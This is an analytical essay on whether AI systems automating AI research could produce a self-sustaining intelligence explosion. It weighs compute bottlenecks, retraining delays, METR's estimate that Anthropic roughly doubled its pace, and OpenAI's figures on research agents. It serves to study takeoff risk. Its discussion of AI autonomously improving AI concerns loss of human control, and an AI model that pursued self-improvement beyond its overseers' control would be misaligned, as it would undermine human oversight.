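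Compute, labour and the pace are all set to 1 today, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI had supported the objection with an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today, however many or however clever the AIs working on it. The table shows the pace for three values of ρ.

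| Research labour compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

In the first row, the three cases are close together. If a company had ten times as much research labour as before and progressed about three times as fast, it could hardly tell whether the limit was 6, 32 or nonexistent. Here early progress is a poor guide to later speed, even without a threshold.

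Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. It objects that economists estimated ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

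More efficient algorithms also allow more experiments on the same computers. Sceptics reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, so they need more compute as the models grow. But according to Forethought, the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

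That is a strong argument against the most extreme version of the objection, but it doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues note that some of the best ideas pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute and fairly small gains with little. If researchers had been limited to the computers of 2016, they might never have found out how good it was.

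Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that one can replace the other. The result corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which means there is no limit to how much AI labour alone could speed up progress. But when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages. On that version, extra researchers were almost useless without extra experiments, and AI labour alone would barely speed up progress.

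We can't determine from the data which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on its final runs, although the categories may not match. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

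Compute could also keep k below 1 without imposing a ceiling. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, doubling the labour raises total effort by only about 26%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses roughly these shares and finds that they cut the returns to AI labour by a factor of about three, to below 1. Progress would then gradually slow down even if AI did all the research, unless companies kept buying computers.

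In 2025 Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite the bottleneck. That wide range seems reasonable given how little anyone has measured. One proposal in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much the budget affects what they achieve. Companies could do this now, before AI takes over the research.

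### How much would training time slow the loop?

Long training runs lengthen the generation time without reducing k. They can therefore slow a takeoff, but they can't by themselves turn a supercritical process into a subcritical one.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay the acceleration. It assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To halve the training time as well, a company uses one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Each doubling of the overall pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

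Retraining delays takeoff much more if AI automates research suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. In one of Forethought's examples, an explosion that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months with 100-day runs and 10 months with 30-day runs. This counts against a very fast takeoff with little warning. Gradual automation would give companies time to shorten their training runs before it was complete, but if automation came as a surprise, the first fully automated researchers would have to wait months for their first successor.

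Companies could shorten their training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Leading runs still take months because companies have used their gains to train more capable models instead of finishing sooner. Eth and Davidson expect that further gains could progressively speed up training and experiments.

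The other way to avoid the delay is to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much improvements after training could advance AI research as a whole. If they could advance it a lot, a takeoff might be well under way before the next training run finished.

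## What do measurements of AI-assisted AI research show?

Fermi's team took their readings while the pile still depended on stray neutrons. AI research still depends on people, so in principle someone could take a similar reading now by measuring how much faster AI improves than people alone could improve it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published figures on how much of its research AI agents can do, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

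### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

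The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to analyse the scores, and other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

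METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released. It dated these models from the day most employees could use them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the view that ability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He says someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that view.

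Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. The unpublished version gave a central estimate just below 2, close to the acceleration of 1.97 that METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement suggests that METR's calculation was sound, but both estimates come from one company's data.

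### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but its reasons for that figure are redacted. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2.

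Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI quadruples the research labour and the company quadruples the compute for experiments, software progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. METR's point about training compute doesn't resolve this problem, because companies also use a lot of compute outside the main training runs.

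If the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful, it is reasonable to say that AI still caused the acceleration. But the need for extra compute matters for predicting future progress, because a feedback loop that needs more chips in each cycle will slow down when the company can't get them.

New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of them. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, described the data best, though several other curves also fitted each measure well. On that line, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method and AI's help with research can produce much the same bend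 on a graph, so we can't tell what caused the bend at Anthropic from the bend alone.

METR's figures give an estimate of k if the formula for a subcritical pile applies to them. If progress would have run at 1.2 without AI's contribution and actually ran at 1.9, the contribution multiplied it by about 1.6, which corresponds to a k of about 0.4. If AI's share were half instead of 80%, k would be about 0.2. Either value would suggest that the threshold is some way off.

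But the formula gives the level at which a pile settles. Fermi's team left their foil in the pile overnight without changing the layers, but nobody can keep the conditions of AI development fixed until its pace settles. A process with k above 1 also passes through 1.6 as it grows. To tell whether AI development is such a process, we need to know whether AI's contribution is still growing and what is making it grow.

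### How much faster do researchers work?

A doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate that boost. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI improves through better software and more training compute. If each supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a four- to ninefold boost to labour.

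She then raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compares ten times as much labour to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would add less, because they would duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which fits surprisingly well. Ryan Greenblatt's earlier estimate, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was far lower. He thought the gain at the time was about 1.55-fold, and that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He also calculated that a fourfold gain in labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

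Code is easier to count than research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone therefore made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree. As an example of how eight times as much code could only double research output, suppose coding accounts for a third of research output and the other two thirds haven't sped up. In a Cobb-Douglas function, where more code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, output would rise by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2. The gain would be smaller if the new code were wordier or worse.

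People's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Experiments should give better evidence, but recruiting a comparison group has become harder as AI has improved. METR (2026) found that in early 2025 open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero effect. Some developers and tasks never entered the experiment, presumably because people who rely heavily on AI don't want to work without it, and the true gain could be much larger for those developers and tasks.

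### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an attempt to measure AI-assisted research work directly. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with agents and judges whether each task succeeded, leaving out cases where it can't tell. It also sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

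OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Their success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

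We can't treat 46% as the share of OpenAI's research that AI does, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and rarely hand over decisions about what to work on. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Changes in the choice of tasks also affect the success rate, which falls as researchers trust agents with harder work and rises as they learn which tasks agents do well. So the rise in success rates between January and July could understate or overstate how much the agents improved.

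The unevenness of agents' success rates across tasks matters more than the average. Suppose a researcher spends half the week monitoring training runs and half writing inference code, and agents instantly do 79% of the first and 25% of the second. The researcher is left with 48% of the work, so the whole job gets done about twice as fast. If agents then learned to do all the monitoring, the speedup would rise only to 2.7 times, but if they instead became as good at inference code as they are at monitoring, it would rise to 4.8 times. Someone who tracked only the average success rate could miss which of these improvements was coming.

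OpenAI similarly warns that its overall pace of progress probably won't rise as quickly as agent use, because tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but a day of agent work isn't necessarily worth a day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, though the company had much more compute than in 2025. The steady decline in posts to OpenAI's help channel for technical problems may be a better sign. Researchers apparently weren't taking their questions to other people instead, which suggests that agents had removed one bottleneck.

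### A one-off speed-up or a self-sustaining loop?

Even if AI has made researchers several times as productive, this could be a one-off gain, like switching to a better programming language. Progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old pace, because researchers would reach the harder problems sooner.

For example, suppose software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research doubles (an r of 1), labour is the only input, and hiring has been doubling cumulative research every year. Efficiency therefore doubles once a year. Then a new AI tool triples every researcher's output but never improves. The middle column of the table shows how many times efficiency doubles in each of the next four years. The last column shows how large the gain in researchers' output would have to be by the end of each year to keep efficiency doubling twice a year.

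| Year after the change | Doublings if output stays tripled | Gain in output needed to keep up two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.3 | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.1 | 16 times |
| 4 | 1.1 | 32 times |

If a tool triples everyone's output once, with no feedback, the pace of progress exactly doubles in the first year. METR's estimate covers about a year since October 2025, so its public figure fits a one-off tripling quite well. By the fourth year, the pace is almost back to normal, even though the tool still triples everyone's output.

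The last column is based on an argument by Cotra. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than it used to, so if the new pace holds for several years, AI must be helping more every year.

Even that wouldn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because the growing help might come from larger models trained on more chips. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace of progress would hold or rise even if the company stopped adding people and computers. No company is likely to try this, so researchers have to estimate what would happen.

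### Two returns that both have to exceed 1

Tadepalli makes such an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, AI progress can speed up research by raising capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, or efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. The model allows some tasks to remain with people, whereas Eth and Davidson's r assumes that AI already does all the research.

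The efficiency return is how many times the supply of AI labour doubles, on the same computers, for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability return concerns a ceiling, which is how much research a company could do if AI labour were unlimited but people still had to do their part. It is the number of times this ceiling doubles for each doubling of effort. The ceiling is

number of human researchers × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

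where σ describes how easily plenty of one kind of research work makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, they can't make up for each other at all, and halving the human-only share doubles the ceiling, as in the simple formula for partial automation. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

Progress speeds up if the smaller of the two returns exceeds 1 and slows down if it is below 1, because neither kind of improvement can replace the other in the long run. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, more and more AI labour is held up until people do their part. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computers over more work.

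Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can handle, which he takes to double every four to seven months. He assumes that research tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer, so each doubling removes the same fraction of the tasks that only people can do. For efficiency, he uses earlier estimates of how quickly algorithms improve on a fixed set of tasks. He compares both growth rates with the growth of research inputs.

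| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The data are compatible both with progress that soon slows sharply and with a rapid runaway. Both central estimates are above 1, which taken at face value implies an explosion, but both intervals extend from well below 1 to well above it. Suppose efficiency is the smaller return, as it was in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Under the doubling-time rule in Eth and Davidson's model, an efficiency return of 0.45 would make each doubling take 2.3 times as long as the last. At 1.07, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last, and at 2.52, about a third less.

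When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. That figure depends on the model, which leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could limit progress. The model also keeps computers and staff fixed, though companies are adding both.

In these estimates, the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful thing to measure. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Measuring capability progress seems less urgent. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time of METR's task lengths at about three months, which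 would raise the capability return, but a higher return wouldn't help if efficiency is limiting progress.

### What AI researchers expected

Before any of these figures appeared, AI researchers were divided about what would follow automation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles itself. OpenAI's agents now seem to be somewhere in the middle of this path.

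Many of the researchers thought they could foresee the run-up to automation, but they disagreed about how fast progress would be once AI develops AI autonomously. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. One company researcher compared the singularity to an "event horizon" because they couldn't see what would come after it.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly by asking participants to suggest others. People who find the idea silly were probably less likely to have written such a paper or to accept the invitation. The split between company and academic researchers is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see evidence that academics don't, but they may also have joined their companies because they already expected rapid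 progress.

The acceleration surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Their surprise is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of a slow takeoff from the same period, though it doesn't show whether the acceleration will last.

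### What data would tell the two apart?

A longer record would help distinguish a one-off gain from a self-sustaining loop. After a one-off gain, the pace should start to fall back in the second year, as in the table above, unless the company adds enough people and computers to compensate, whereas in a self-sustaining loop the pace should hold or rise without these additions. The record should include unreleased models, dated from when employees began to use them, because those models help build the next ones.

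However, these measurements are becoming less informative. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum, so a continuing acceleration could look like a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from METR's own evaluations of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

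Companies could also measure the feedback more directly by giving one research team the newest model and a similar team an older one, for example from six months earlier. The difference in their results would show how much one round of improvement adds to the next, and repeating the test would show whether that amount was growing. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that has caused a lot of trouble for METR's experiments. The company would lose some progress by holding one team back, but it would get a measurement that surveys can't provide.

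To interpret the results, researchers would need to know how much compute each company uses for experiments and how quickly that is growing, which is largely what METR and Tadepalli disagree about. Researchers would also need the rate of efficiency progress in the latest models, which companies know much better than outsiders. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

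Interruptions can be hard to use as natural experiments because researchers shift their work elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing allotted to training experiments with them fell by 59% in the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Measuring Astra's contribution to research would have required separating the effect of losing it from the effect of the redirected work.

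The pace of progress in a second year would show whether the acceleration was a one-off gain or is compounding. But Cotra calculates that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, so the takeoff might be nearly over by the time those data are available.
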